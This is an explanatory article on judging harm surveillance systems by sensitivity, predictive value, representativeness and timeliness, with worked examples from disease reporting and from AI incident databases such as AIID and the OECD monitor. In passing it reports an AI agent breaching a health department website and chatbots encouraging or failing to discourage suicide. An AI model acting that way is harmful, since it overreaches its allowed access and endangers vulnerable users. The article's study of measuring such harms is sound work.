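# Evaluating harm surveillance systems by sensitivity, completeness and timeliness, from public health to AI incidents

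## How a surveillance system is judged

Public health surveillance is the organised, continuing collection, analysis and use of data about a harm, usually a disease or an injury, to guide action. A health department that gathers doctors' reports of measles runs a surveillance system, and so does an agency that gathers reports of illness after vaccination. Public databases, reporting schemes and reviews of companies' internal logs now do the same for harms and near harms that involve artificial intelligence (AI). "AI incident monitor" is a general name for all of these.

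In any harm surveillance system, some people who suffer the harm never report it, some reports are mistaken, and some arrive too late to help anyone. Epidemiologists have explicit criteria for measuring these failures. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published them as guidelines in 1988 and revised them in 2001. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) later adapted them.

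### What surveillance is for

*Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues, 2001) lists nine uses for surveillance data: acting on individual cases, estimating how much illness a disease causes, following trends and spotting outbreaks, planning programmes, evaluating policies, noticing changes in health practices, allocating money, describing the course of a disease and supporting research. These uses require quite different things from a system. A nurse who wants to protect the family of a person with hepatitis A needs to know about that case within days. Someone who wants to know whether hepatitis has risen over ten years can do without most individual cases, provided the system misses about the same share every year.

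Every surveillance system needs a case definition, a written rule for deciding whether an event counts. For an infectious disease, the rule may combine symptoms, laboratory results and facts about person, place and time, and it often sorts cases into grades. *Data quality monitoring and surveillance system evaluation* (Brazil, Ciancio and colleagues, 2014) describes a European scheme in which a case is "possible" on clinical signs alone, "probable" if there are also links to other cases and preliminary laboratory evidence, and "confirmed" only on laboratory proof. The choice of grade affects every figure below, since a system that counts only confirmed cases will miss every untested patient.

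### Waiting for reports and seeking cases

In passive surveillance, doctors, laboratories and hospitals report what they find to the health department on their own initiative, while in active surveillance the department contacts them to ask for reports. *Guidelines for Evaluating Surveillance Systems* (Klaucke, Buehler and colleagues, 1988 edition) describes a comparison of the two in Vermont. The state's existing passive system took unsolicited reports of notifiable diseases. For the active system, a health department employee telephoned a random sample of medical practices every week and asked for cases.

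Active surveillance costs more than passive surveillance. In 1983, Kentucky officials spent $3,764 on staff and $535 on telephone calls to seek out cases of hepatitis A. They found nine cases that the passive system would have missed, and averted an estimated seven more by giving those patients' contacts preventive treatment. The cost was roughly $480 for each extra case found, or a little over $600 for each infection prevented. That looks cheap, but nine cases is a small number to draw conclusions from.

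Actively seeking cases or requiring reports by law may improve a system in some respects but not others. Klaucke and colleagues cite a study in which active surveillance detected a larger share of cases but did not speed up reporting. Brazil and colleagues think a legal duty to report may capture more of the diagnosed cases, and perhaps do so faster, but is unlikely to make the recorded cases more representative or the entries more accurate.

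### The list of criteria

The 1988 list has seven criteria. Simplicity, flexibility (how easily the system adapts to a new disease or definition) and acceptability (people's willingness to take part) concern how the system runs. Sensitivity, positive predictive value, representativeness and timeliness concern how well its records match reality, and the rest of this account is about these four. In 2001 German and colleagues added stability, meaning that the system works without breakdowns, and made data quality a separate criterion. In 1988 data quality was a topic under representativeness.

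Later guidance extended the list for particular uses. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* (Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, 2004) added predictive value negative, the chance that there is no outbreak when the system signals none. *Evaluating Behavioral Health Surveillance Systems* (Azofeifa, Stroup and colleagues, 2018) adapted the criteria to drug use, suicide and mental illness. It added informatics capabilities and population coverage, which is how closely the people the system observes match those it is meant to describe.

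### Right reports, wrong reports and missed cases

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system records. Positive predictive value, which CDC calls "predictive value positive", is the share of recorded cases that are true. If a harm affects 1,000 people in a year and the system records 120 cases, of which 90 are true and 30 are mistaken, its sensitivity is 9% and its positive predictive value is 75%.

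| | True case | Not a case | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported | A = 90 | B = 30 | 120 |
| Not reported | C = 910 | D = unknown | unknown |
| Total | 1,000 | unknown | unknown |

Sensitivity is A/(A+C), here 90/1,000, or 9%. Positive predictive value is A/(A+B), here 90/120, or 75%. Checking only the reports would make the system look good, even though it misses 91% of the harm. Dividing all 120 reports by 1,000 without checking them would give a sensitivity of 12%, a third too high, because it would count the 30 mistaken reports as detections.

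Klaucke and colleagues cite a review of 1,604 patients whom seven hospitals had admitted with a stroke-related diagnosis. The reviewers confirmed a stroke in 903, a positive predictive value of 56%. Two of the formulas for positive predictive value in WHO's 2006 guide, *Communicable disease surveillance and response systems*, are actually formulas for sensitivity, because they divide by the number of actual cases.

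Cell D is unknown because nobody lists the people who neither suffered the harm nor appeared in a report. Without D, an evaluator cannot calculate specificity, D/(B+D), the share of non-cases that the system correctly leaves out. Brazil and colleagues say that specificity does not apply to systems that record individual cases. It does apply to outbreak detection, where an evaluator can count the weeks that had no outbreak and no alarm.

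Sensitivity can also mean a system's ability to detect outbreaks. A system can miss most cases and still pick up a large outbreak. If each case has an independent 9% chance of entering the system, an outbreak of 50 cases will almost certainly produce at least one report, while an outbreak of five will produce none about 62% of the time. Even then, a report or two may not be enough for anyone to see a cluster. In Minnesota, laboratory subtyping of *E. coli* O157:H7 gave officials finer detail on each case, which let them detect outbreaks that would otherwise have gone unrecognised. Predictive value can also be measured for outbreaks, as the share of apparent outbreaks that prove real. Both measures need an agreed definition of an outbreak. Buehler and colleagues consider a statistical rise above the usual rate a reason to investigate, but not enough to establish an outbreak. They leave the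 definition to the health authority concerned, which must judge whether the change warrants its attention.

### Sensitivity as a product of stages

A case passes through several stages before it becomes a record. Klaucke and colleagues name three for disease: the patient seeks care, a clinician makes the diagnosis, and somebody reports it. German and colleagues put another condition before these, that the event is occurring in the population at all. For harms in general the three stages become noticing, recognising and reporting, and sensitivity is their product:

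sensitivity = P(noticed) × P(recognised, if noticed) × P(reported, if recognised)

Multiplying 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 gives 0.09, the same 9% as in the table. Of 1,000 cases, people notice that something went wrong in 600, 300 of those get the right explanation, and 90 of those reach the system. Each probability applies only to the cases that passed the previous stage. Combining a reporting rate from hospital patients with the other two rates from the general population may give a wrong product, because serious cases are probably easier to recognise and more likely to be reported.

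Perfect reporting would raise sensitivity only from 9% to 30%, because 700 cases drop out before anyone could report them. Brazil and colleagues call these earlier losses under-ascertainment and the loss at the reporting step, here 210 cases, underreporting. Health agencies can look for underreporting in hospital and laboratory files, but finding under-ascertainment takes separate studies of the population. Completeness of cases ordinarily means the same as sensitivity, but Brazil and colleagues use "external completeness" for the reporting step only. Readers therefore need to know the denominator to interpret either figure. By the narrower definition, the system above is 30% complete because it holds 90 of the 300 recognised cases, but it is only 9% sensitive because there were 1,000 cases in all.

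For a single event, sensitivity is the detection probability, the chance that one harmful event of a stated kind enters the system. The kind must be stated because an average can hide large differences. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases are severe and have a 45% chance of entering the system, while the other 900 are mild and have a 5% chance. The system then records 45 severe and 45 mild cases, so its sensitivity is again 9%, although no case has a 9% chance of detection.

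### Why rare harms produce weak flags

Positive predictive value depends on how common the harm is as well as on the quality of the test or rule. This matters most when somebody applies a rule to every record in a large collection, because every record then gets a verdict and specificity has a meaning again. Write *p* for prevalence, the share of records that contain a true case. Then:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

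When a harm is present in only 0.15% of records, most flags from a rule with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity are wrong. Among 100,000 records, the rule flags 135 of the 150 true cases. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,850 records without the harm, or about 999, so only 135 of about 1,134 flags are right, or about 12%. If the harm were present in 15% of records, about 94% of the rule's flags would be right.

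For rare harms, improving specificity therefore raises predictive value far more than improving sensitivity does. Perfect sensitivity would raise predictive value from 12% to about 13%. A specificity of 99.9%, which cuts the false flags to about 100, would raise it to 57%. Reviewers who confirm each flag by hand can tolerate a low predictive value if they have enough staff, but a published count of raw flags would overstate this harm more than sevenfold.

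### Who is missing, what is blank and how late reports arrive

Representativeness is how closely the recorded cases match all cases in time, place and the people affected. In the example with severe and mild cases, half of the recorded cases are severe, compared with only a tenth of all cases, so anyone who assumed the record was typical would think the harm much more severe than it is. Azofeifa and colleagues distinguish representativeness from sensitivity, which concerns how many events the system captures. A system with low sensitivity could be representative if it missed cases at random, though there is rarely a good reason to expect that.

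Klaucke and colleagues cite an evaluation of hepatitis reporting in a Washington State county. It suggested that hepatitis B cases among gay men, and cases of what was then called non-A non-B hepatitis among transfusion recipients, were especially likely to go unreported. The record therefore seemed to understate sex between men and transfusion as risk factors, which a prevention programme needs to know about. Other gaps result from a system's design. Azofeifa and colleagues point out that the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health leaves out active-duty soldiers, prisoners and homeless people who do not use shelters.

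Calculating a rate adds another source of error because it requires dividing the count by the exposure, the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. For disease, the usual stand-in is population size, which often comes from another body, such as the census bureau. Klaucke and colleagues warn that that body's categories of age, race or residence may not match those in the case reports.

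Completeness can refer to fields as well as cases. Field completeness is the share of a record's entries that are filled in. Among HIV records from the WHO European Region for 2009, Brazil and colleagues report an age in 99% but a CD4 count, which measures the state of the immune system, in only 27%. CDC's *7.5 Key Characteristics of Data Quality in Public Health Surveillance* defines data as complete only when no case is missing and every variable has an entry. An evaluator can count blank fields in an afternoon using only the database, but can't count missing cases that way. An unexplained figure of "95% complete" is more likely to refer to fields than to cases.

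WHO's *Communicable disease surveillance and response systems* adds completeness of reporting sites, which is the share of clinics or hospitals that sent in the expected form. This measure works where sites must report even when they have seen no cases, a practice known as zero reporting. Officials can then tell a clinic with no cases from one that has stopped reporting.

Timeliness is the time between two steps, which need to be named because the result depends on which steps are chosen. The usual interval runs from the onset of the harm to its report. Buehler and colleagues measure from exposure to the agent to the first public health intervention, with milestones in between for symptoms, visits to a doctor or pharmacy, data capture and transfer, the automated alert and the investigation. These milestones make it possible to trace a long total delay to the step that causes it. How much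 delay is tolerable depends on the harm. For the gut infection shigellosis, one study found a delay long enough for the disease to spread further. Lead poisoning can build up in children who show no symptoms, and German and colleagues argue that for harms with such long latent periods, quick data on exposure may be more useful than quick case reports.

WHO measures timeliness differently, as the share of reports that arrive by a deadline, and this share can also mislead, depending on its denominator. Suppose officials expect 100 reports, 40 arrive, and 36 of those are on time. Timeliness is 36% of the reports expected but 90% of the reports received. WHO uses the second calculation for systems without zero reporting, because nobody knows how many reports to expect. In those systems, a site that stops reporting does not lower the score.

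### Why the criteria pull against each other

An official who wants to catch more cases can loosen the case definition. Suppose this doubles the correct reports from 90 to 180 but leaves investigators with 330 mistaken reports to follow up instead of 30. Sensitivity rises from 9% to 18%, while predictive value falls from 75% to 35%. Tightening the definition has the opposite effect. German and colleagues observe that efforts to raise both measures at once, such as laboratory confirmation or follow-up calls, tend to make a system more complex, which can slow it down, make it harder to adapt and discourage people from supplying reports. These efforts also tend to cost more, though automation may offset part of the expense.

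The right balance depends on the system's purpose, so CDC's guidelines set no pass mark. If each report sends a nurse to a household, a low predictive value means that nurses waste many visits on false reports. Officials may reasonably accept many false alarms in return for speed when the aim is early warning of a dangerous outbreak. ECDC's schedule reflects such choices, with data collected once a year for most of its 52 diseases and conditions but every week for influenza. Reassurance is probably the most demanding purpose. Before officials infer from a lack of alerts that there has been no attack or outbreak, Buehler and colleagues require that the system has already been shown to detect events "of the kind and size being dismissed".

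A surveillance system with low sensitivity can still show a trend if its sensitivity stays reasonably constant, as Klaucke and colleagues noted in 1988 and German and colleagues later repeated. If sensitivity is steady at 9%, a rise from 1,000 cases to 1,500 appears as a rise from 90 correct reports to 135. The 50% increase is accurate, although both counts are far too low. But the reports would show the same increase if the number of cases had stayed at 1,000 and sensitivity had risen to 13.5%. Publicity about a harm, a new diagnostic test or a change in how data are collected can each raise sensitivity, so investigators of an apparent outbreak often begin by checking for a false increase of this kind.

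Small counts also make trends harder to detect. If cases enter the record independently, a count of 90 varies by about 10% from year to year by chance, so a real rise of 10% would be hard to see. With all 1,000 cases on record, chance variation would be about 3%.

### What it takes to measure sensitivity

German and colleagues say that measuring sensitivity requires data from outside the system, to establish how often the harm occurs in the population, and validation of the system's own data, to establish which reports are right. In the table, validation confirms 90 of the 120 reports (A = 90), and outside data supply the 910 cases the system missed (C = 910). Predictive value mainly requires validation, and a system that keeps notes on its own investigations can often calculate it without outside help, although some evaluators have to confirm reports against medical records. I therefore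 expect predictive value to be better known than sensitivity, because a system can improve its predictive value by checking its own reports, but this won't reveal cases that were never reported.

The outside data usually come from a reference standard, an independent record or sample that evaluators treat as closest to the truth. For disease, this is often a set of medical records or a registry. Where no single source is good enough, evaluators can estimate the total from the overlap between incomplete lists, a method called capture-recapture. They can also plant artificial events, known as seeded cases, and count how many the system finds. All of these methods give estimates, and WHO considers it "almost impossible" to know the true number of cases in a population and usually impractical to get highly accurate figures for sensitivity. The problem is harder for suicidal thoughts, for which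 there may be no agreed standard of truth, so Azofeifa and colleagues use statistical modelling and simulation as well as capture-recapture.

A single sensitivity figure may not be enough even when the data are good. German and colleagues advise evaluators to consider calculating sensitivity separately for each data source, condition or year. Comparing several years shows whether sensitivity has held steady, and so whether the system's trends can be trusted.

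## What the records of AI incident monitors show

CDC's guidelines have an evaluator describe a surveillance system's purpose, case definition and sources, and the route a report takes from the event to the database, before measuring the system. An evaluator could do this for the three public databases that collect reports of AI harms of every kind. These are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). All three rely mainly on news stories, and no company has a legal duty to send them anything.

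### How an event becomes an entry

AIID is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, and aims to help people learn from past failures, as aviation databases do. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide what to do with it. The case definition covers alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions for applying this definition: whether there is a specific event, whether the source identifies an AI system, whether that system helped to cause the event, whether harm or a credible near harm followed, and whether at least one source supports the essential facts. For an event to count as a near harm, something outside the system must have prevented the harm.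 A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power meets this condition, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't.

AIID keeps reports separate from incidents, so ten articles about one crash should produce one numbered incident with ten reports attached. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives the total number of reports in May 2026 as 6,173. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents that year, or about four reports per incident.

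The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wants its monitor to track events in real time and supply evidence for policy. It calls an event an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms an AI hazard.

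The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost entirely automatic process. The news platform Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI. A small language model discards the groups that look unrelated to harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and each group takes the label most of its articles received. Another model writes the summary and fills in the details from three articles, then checks whether the event belongs with any of the ten most similar existing entries. The published steps include no human review of individual entries.

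AIAAIC, like AIID, accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The database also includes controversies.

| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
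| What counts | Alleged harms and near harms | Harms (incidents) and plausible future harms (hazards) | Public incidents and controversies |
| How stories arrive | People submit them | Software gathers them | People submit them |
| Who or what decides | Human editors | Language models | Human reviewers |
| Size | 1,460 incidents in 2026 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in 2026 | 905 incidents in May 2024 |

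The OECD's figures come from the same 2026 count by Mengesha and colleagues as AIID's, and they add up to 14,530. By 12 November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 entries, up from about 17,991 when it was listing entries from 29 September. This increase works out to roughly 22 new entries a day. The monitor's methodology page gives two different rates, around 10 a day and an average of 30. Some of the growth may come from old events, because the OECD is reprocessing entries from before November 2024, when it changed its classification method.

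AIID's newest incident in mid-November 2026 was number 1828, but incident numbers do not give a reliable total because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. The gap between incident numbers and the total is large in AIAAIC, where Agarwal and Nene list an entry numbered 1449 from a time when the database held 905 incidents.

### Which stories count

The same story can be classified differently under the three definitions. On 12 November 2026, the newest entries in the OECD monitor included a forecast that Germany might lose about 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and a story about Microsoft's lobbying against a US ban on Chinese components for data centres. The software had classified both as hazards. A survey that found employers had asked 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI to come back was classified as an incident. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID's editors to leave out forecasts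 and general claims that can't be traced to identifiable events, unless there is a good reason for an exception. AIID would therefore probably have rejected all three entries.

Agarwal and Nene looked at six of AIAAIC's entries for 2024 and thought three might not qualify as incidents under other definitions. One of the three was about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions.

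These choices affect any total. More than a third of the OECD entries that Mengesha and colleagues counted were hazards, so the total of 18,935 is not a count of harms. The definitions also affect which cases count as missed or mistaken. Under AIAAIC's definition, a harm that stays private is not an incident, so its absence from the database does not count as a missed case. An allegation meets AIID's definition whether or not it later proves true, so a false allegation does not count as a mistaken report. To measure sensitivity or predictive value, an evaluator has to start from a definition of the harm itself.

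### Counting entries and counting cases

Mengesha and colleagues tried to use the databases to estimate how many conversations a year involve a chatbot encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it, when a US user is thinking of it. They searched the OECD monitor for US entries about chatbots or AI-generated content that involved death, physical injury or psychological harm. The search produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025.

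Most of the 77 were duplicates or composite stories. The duplicates were multiple entries about the same death or the lawsuit that followed it. The composite stories were articles about a pattern or a general danger, not a specific event. After Mengesha and colleagues removed both, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

If each entry stands for one case, the predictive value for 2025 was 3 out of 77, or about 4%. The discarded articles could still be accurate as news, since a second entry about a real death is wrong only as a count. Better merging would remove duplicates and a stricter case definition would remove composite stories, but Mengesha and colleagues do not say how many of the 74 discarded entries were of each kind. Raw matches rose almost tenfold in a year, while individual cases rose from one to three, which is too few to establish a trend.

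The OECD's method makes duplicates likely. Its software attaches articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles will probably appear as separate events. Lawsuits and official inquiries usually come much later. For example, one entry dated 10 November 2026 is about Australia's plan for an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June. If the monitor already had an entry for the breach, it counted the breach twice.

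The AIID search gave 12 matches for 2025. Six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were safety tests in which researchers got a chatbot to give harmful answers, and three were composite stories. The share of individual cases was much higher than in the OECD monitor, probably because AIID's human editors had already combined reports of the same event. Counting harms instead of entries, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a total between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of these harms came from two composite stories, one about an OpenAI statement on users who show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

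Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to find the AIID matches. They compared its answers to two questions with those of human assessors. The model's answers fell within the range of disagreement among the assessors, but the researchers consider the test too small to be statistically meaningful.

A single entry can also cover many victims. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database added, as one incident, a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. An editor could reasonably record the scandal as one event or as one event per family. Atherton and McGregor allow both a record for a whole campaign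 and separate records for its parts, if each is useful to people searching the database. This is sensible for an archive, but it means that researchers can't use a fixed ratio to convert entries into cases.

Even the three cases left from the 77 are only weakly confirmed. The reviewers in the stroke study could check medical records to see whether a patient had had a stroke. Someone checking an incident database usually has only the news articles, and can confirm that an entry matches them but not that they are right. AIID's editors do not adjudicate the claims in their sources, and the OECD does not independently verify its articles. Measuring the true predictive value would require investigators with access to chat logs, company records or court findings. For now, the share of entries left after removing duplicates and composite stories is better understood as an upper limit on that value.

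### Facts that editors cannot establish

Public sources lack many of the facts an investigator would want. Paeth and colleagues, who edit or work with AIID, cite the exact model and its configuration, and the number of people harmed or exposed. Companies may not know these facts either, because their logs may have missed the event or been destroyed, and because users can alter a system's behaviour through their inputs. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect some gaps to remain even where the law requires companies to report. They add that causation is more fundamentally uncertain, because deciding that an AI system caused a harm means judging what would have happened without it.

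*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the 962 incidents that AIID held in March 2025. Both the developer and the deployer (the person or organisation using the system) were unknown in 9.4% of them. About 80% of the incidents with neither identified involved deepfakes, which people often post anonymously. Excluding incomplete records from an analysis would therefore remove a disproportionate number of deepfake cases.

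AIID has tried to fill the gaps by inviting the companies responsible to respond. Editors had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents as responses, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% of these reports did not meet AIID's definition of a response. Most recorded what victims, legislators or other people had said, or a company's answer to a journalist. The few official statements gave little detail about what had gone wrong.

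A filled-in field can also mislead. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event if they can find it. Otherwise, editors may use, in order of preference, the date when the harm first occurred, the date of a lawsuit or investigation, the date of the first public report, or the publication date of the main article. This rule is reasonable and would allow every record to have a date, but an evaluator who reported that the date field was 100% complete would be mixing dates of harm with dates of publication.

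A language model fills in the fields in the OECD monitor. Of the first 16 entries listed on 12 November 2026, all had an industry filled in and 15 had a type of harm, but only seven had the system's degree of autonomy. The sample is tiny, and some blanks may mean that the field did not apply. It is also unclear how often the model's values are right, since it infers them from news stories that may not contain the answer.

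Some information is missing because a database has no field for it. When Agarwal and Nene compared AIID and AIAAIC in 2024, only six fields matched: identifier, headline, description, date, developer and deployer. Only AIAAIC recorded country and sector, and AIID recorded who was harmed in a way that AIAAIC did not. They found it hard to judge the severity of incidents from either database.

A partial remedy is to record how sure an editor is. Paeth and colleagues describe a scheme for classifying the technical causes of AIID incidents that marks each fact as "known" or "potential". When they wrote, it covered 188 of the more than 750 incidents. Another scheme, for types of harm, covered 214. Its designers repeatedly revised their definitions and instructions so that different people would classify the same incident alike, which reduced disagreements but did not eliminate them.

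### Whose harms reach the news

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between an AI harm and a database entry. The harm must be detectable, and somebody must attribute it to an AI system, make a record that survives, and disclose it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. These stages divide noticing, recognising and reporting more finely, and their probabilities multiply in the same way. If a dramatic harm had an 80% chance of passing each stage, about 26% of such harms would become entries. If a less visible harm had a 30% chance at each stage, only about 0.07% would. The dramatic harm would be about 360 times as likely to appear, although its chance of passing each stage is less than three times as high.

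Those percentages are invented, but the direction of the bias is fairly clear. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include a US chatbot's shocking answer that spreads on social media, or a fatal crash involving a self-driving car, but to miss a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Applicants can't see the pattern, and journalists are unlikely to write about it.

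Richards and colleagues found in 2025 that AIID's reports came almost exclusively from English-language media. Agarwal and Nene found in 2024 that the *Guardian* supplied more reports than any other outlet, and that the other top outlets were also British or American. They also found that six named submitters, together with all the anonymous ones, accounted for more than 70% of the incidents.

In such a small group, individual interests affect the data. Richards and colleagues note that seven incidents concern ShotSpotter, a product that police use to locate gunfire, and suspect that this reflects the choices of a few editors. They also warn against using the number of articles attached to an incident as a measure of public attention. One prolific submitter said they stopped adding articles when new ones became repetitive or they ran out of time.

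AIID's coverage may have widened since. Of the five reports on its home page in mid-November 2026, one came from Slovenia's medical chamber and another from a Japanese city government. The OECD monitor draws on news from many countries, and only three of those 16 newest entries were about the United States. In AIAAIC, the United States accounted for 47% of the incidents in 2024, followed by the United Kingdom with 6.5%.

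The 47% probably reflects bias in part, but Americans may also use more AI and therefore suffer more harm from it. An evaluator needs to know the American share of all AI harms to measure representativeness, and no database contains that figure. The composition of a database can give reason to suspect bias, especially when one language or a few submitters dominate, but it can't show how large the bias is.

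Trends in the number of entries can mislead too. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported 108 new incident numbers for November 2025 to January 2026, and a later report (Atherton, 2026) reported 148 for May to July 2026, an increase of 37%. Some of this increase reflects the editors' work rather than a rise in harm, because the later batch included incidents they had found while working through older reporting and a concentrated collection of reports from Kosovo.

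The OECD tries to adjust for changes in news coverage by showing incidents as a share of all AI news, and says that this share has fallen. The share is useful for studying the media, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of people's exposure to AI systems. If journalists write more about company finances and data centres, the share will fall even if AI systems are harming people just as often.

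Incident databases can also prompt the news coverage they draw on. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AIID blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a "study". Such publicity could raise the number of database entries even if the number of frauds stayed the same.

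### Watching the news for disease

Epidemiologists also look for harm in the news. ProMED, like AIID, uses expert moderators to select its outbreak reports, while HealthMap, like the OECD monitor, gathers online reports automatically. Both are used mainly to detect outbreaks, and one early story about a cluster of unexplained pneumonia can be enough for that. Health officials can then investigate, laboratories can look for the cause, and official case counts may follow. An evaluator can later compare the news alert with the official record.

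AI databases can do something similar for a new type of harm. A single well-documented voice-cloning scam shows that such scams are possible, and banks can act on it without knowing how many others there have been. The difference is that often no further evidence follows the news story, because no laboratory can test for most AI harms and no agency keeps an official count.

Abraham and colleagues tried to apply another practice from disease control, classifying a situation broadly when the data will not support a precise rate. They proposed six phases for any type of AI harm, running from no recorded occurrence, through rapid expansion, to a harm that is rare and under control. They fitted statistical models to AIID's incidents involving self-driving vehicles and deepfakes, adjusting for publicity, reporting delays and the amount of use. For deepfakes, they had to estimate use from the popularity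 of eight open-source projects on the software site GitHub, which leaves out commercial services. They concluded that the models were inadequate on their own and that expert panels should decide the phase, using the models as one source of information. This seems fair, although the result will depend partly on who sits on the panel.

### Why missed cases leave no trace

A database supplies only the top row of the table, the reported cases. AIID had six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts linked to chatbots in the United States in 2025. Its sensitivity was 60% if there were ten such cases that year and 0.1% if there were 6,000. Checking the six entries would not help to choose between these figures, because the entries would be the same either way.

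Comparing the AIID and OECD results does not solve the problem either. Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases probably draw on largely the same sources, so a death that no newspaper covered is likely to be missing from both.

Mengesha and colleagues had to use data from outside the databases to estimate the scale of harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to an estimate of all US chatbot users, and used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbots responded badly. They estimated that there were about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of conversations in which users raised the subject grew faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly appears to have fallen from 60% to about a third.

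These figures are rough. OpenAI's rate of bad responses came from deliberately challenging conversations, so applying it to all conversations probably overstates the harm. Mengesha and colleagues also had to assume that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's. When they allowed for uncertainty of this size, their model gave a 59% probability that harm per conversation was falling while use was growing.

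A sensitivity calculation needs the same case definition in its numerator and denominator. Dividing AIID's six cases by 4 million would not give its sensitivity, because a bad response from a chatbot is a different event from an injury or a suicide. A matching comparison is possible for self-driving vehicles, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions.

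## Checking reports against an independent record

To measure a surveillance system's sensitivity, an evaluator finds true cases from another source and counts how many of them the system recorded. If a region's laboratories confirmed 200 cases of measles last year and the health department has 120 of them on file, the department's sensitivity for those cases is 60%. California's collision reports can be used to check the AI Incident Database in this way because they come from outside it.

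The evaluator has to start from the reference standard, here the laboratory list, because starting from the department's own reports would test only their predictive value. Both lists must use the same case definition and cover the same place and period, and the evaluator needs a rule for deciding when two entries describe the same case. If the department misspelt a patient's name and the evaluator fails to link the two entries, a case the department recorded will look like one it missed.

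Some evaluators compare totals instead of matching cases, often because privacy rules or missing names prevent matching. Comparing totals is quicker, but mistaken reports inflate the result.

The margin of error depends on the number of reference cases, *n*. For an observed sensitivity *p*, the approximate 95% interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 120 matches out of 200, the interval runs from about 53% to 67%. With 12 out of 20, it runs from about 39% to 81%, no matter how many reports the department has on file. The formula accounts only for chance, not for mistakes in the reference, which are often the larger problem.

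### How the reference changes the answer

CDC's *Lesson 5*, a training text on surveillance, follows 100 people with *Shigella* infections, based on a study of US reporting in 1975. Only six of the 100 infections reached the health department. The share that the department "caught" depends on which group an evaluator uses as the reference:

| Reference | Cases | Share reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
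| Everyone infected | 100 | 6% |
| People with symptoms | 76 | 8% |
| People who saw a doctor | 28 | 21% |
| People whose doctor ordered a culture | 9 | 67% |
| People with a positive culture | 7 | 86% |

An evaluator would find that a department misses one case in seven using laboratory files, but 94 in 100 if it were possible to test the whole population. The results differ because laboratory files reveal only underreporting, the failure to report diagnosed cases. CDC estimates that reporting of rare and serious diseases such as rabies, plague and botulism may approach 100% of diagnosed cases, but that estimate excludes cases that were never diagnosed.

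The share of cases that never reach a clinic also varies by disease. *Shigella* made about three-quarters of infected people ill, but only around one in five dengue cases has symptoms, according to *Estimating the prevalence of infectious diseases from under-reported age-dependent compulsorily notification databases*. Clinic records would therefore be a very poor reference for dengue infections, though they could still be a reasonable one for severe dengue.

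### Diseases, drugs and vaccines

Doyle, Glynn and Groseclose (2002), in *Completeness of notifiable infectious disease reporting in the United States*, reviewed 33 studies that had measured the share of cases reported between 1970 and 1999. The share ranged from 9% to 99% and depended most on the disease. It averaged 79% for AIDS, tuberculosis and sexually transmitted diseases as a group, and 49% for all other diseases combined. Health departments often run programmes to find cases of the diseases in the first group, which probably explains much of the gap. The place, period and design of a study had no detectable association with its result.

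A later check in North Carolina found much less complete reporting. Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues (2011), in *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006*, searched the state's surveillance records for patients to whom eight healthcare systems had assigned a diagnosis code for a notifiable disease. For 49 of the 53 diseases, the records included fewer than half of the patients. Some of the gap may come from the diagnosis codes, which hospitals assign largely for billing. A code may reflect an old infection or a suspected one that a later test ruled out, and such patients would be counted as missed cases.

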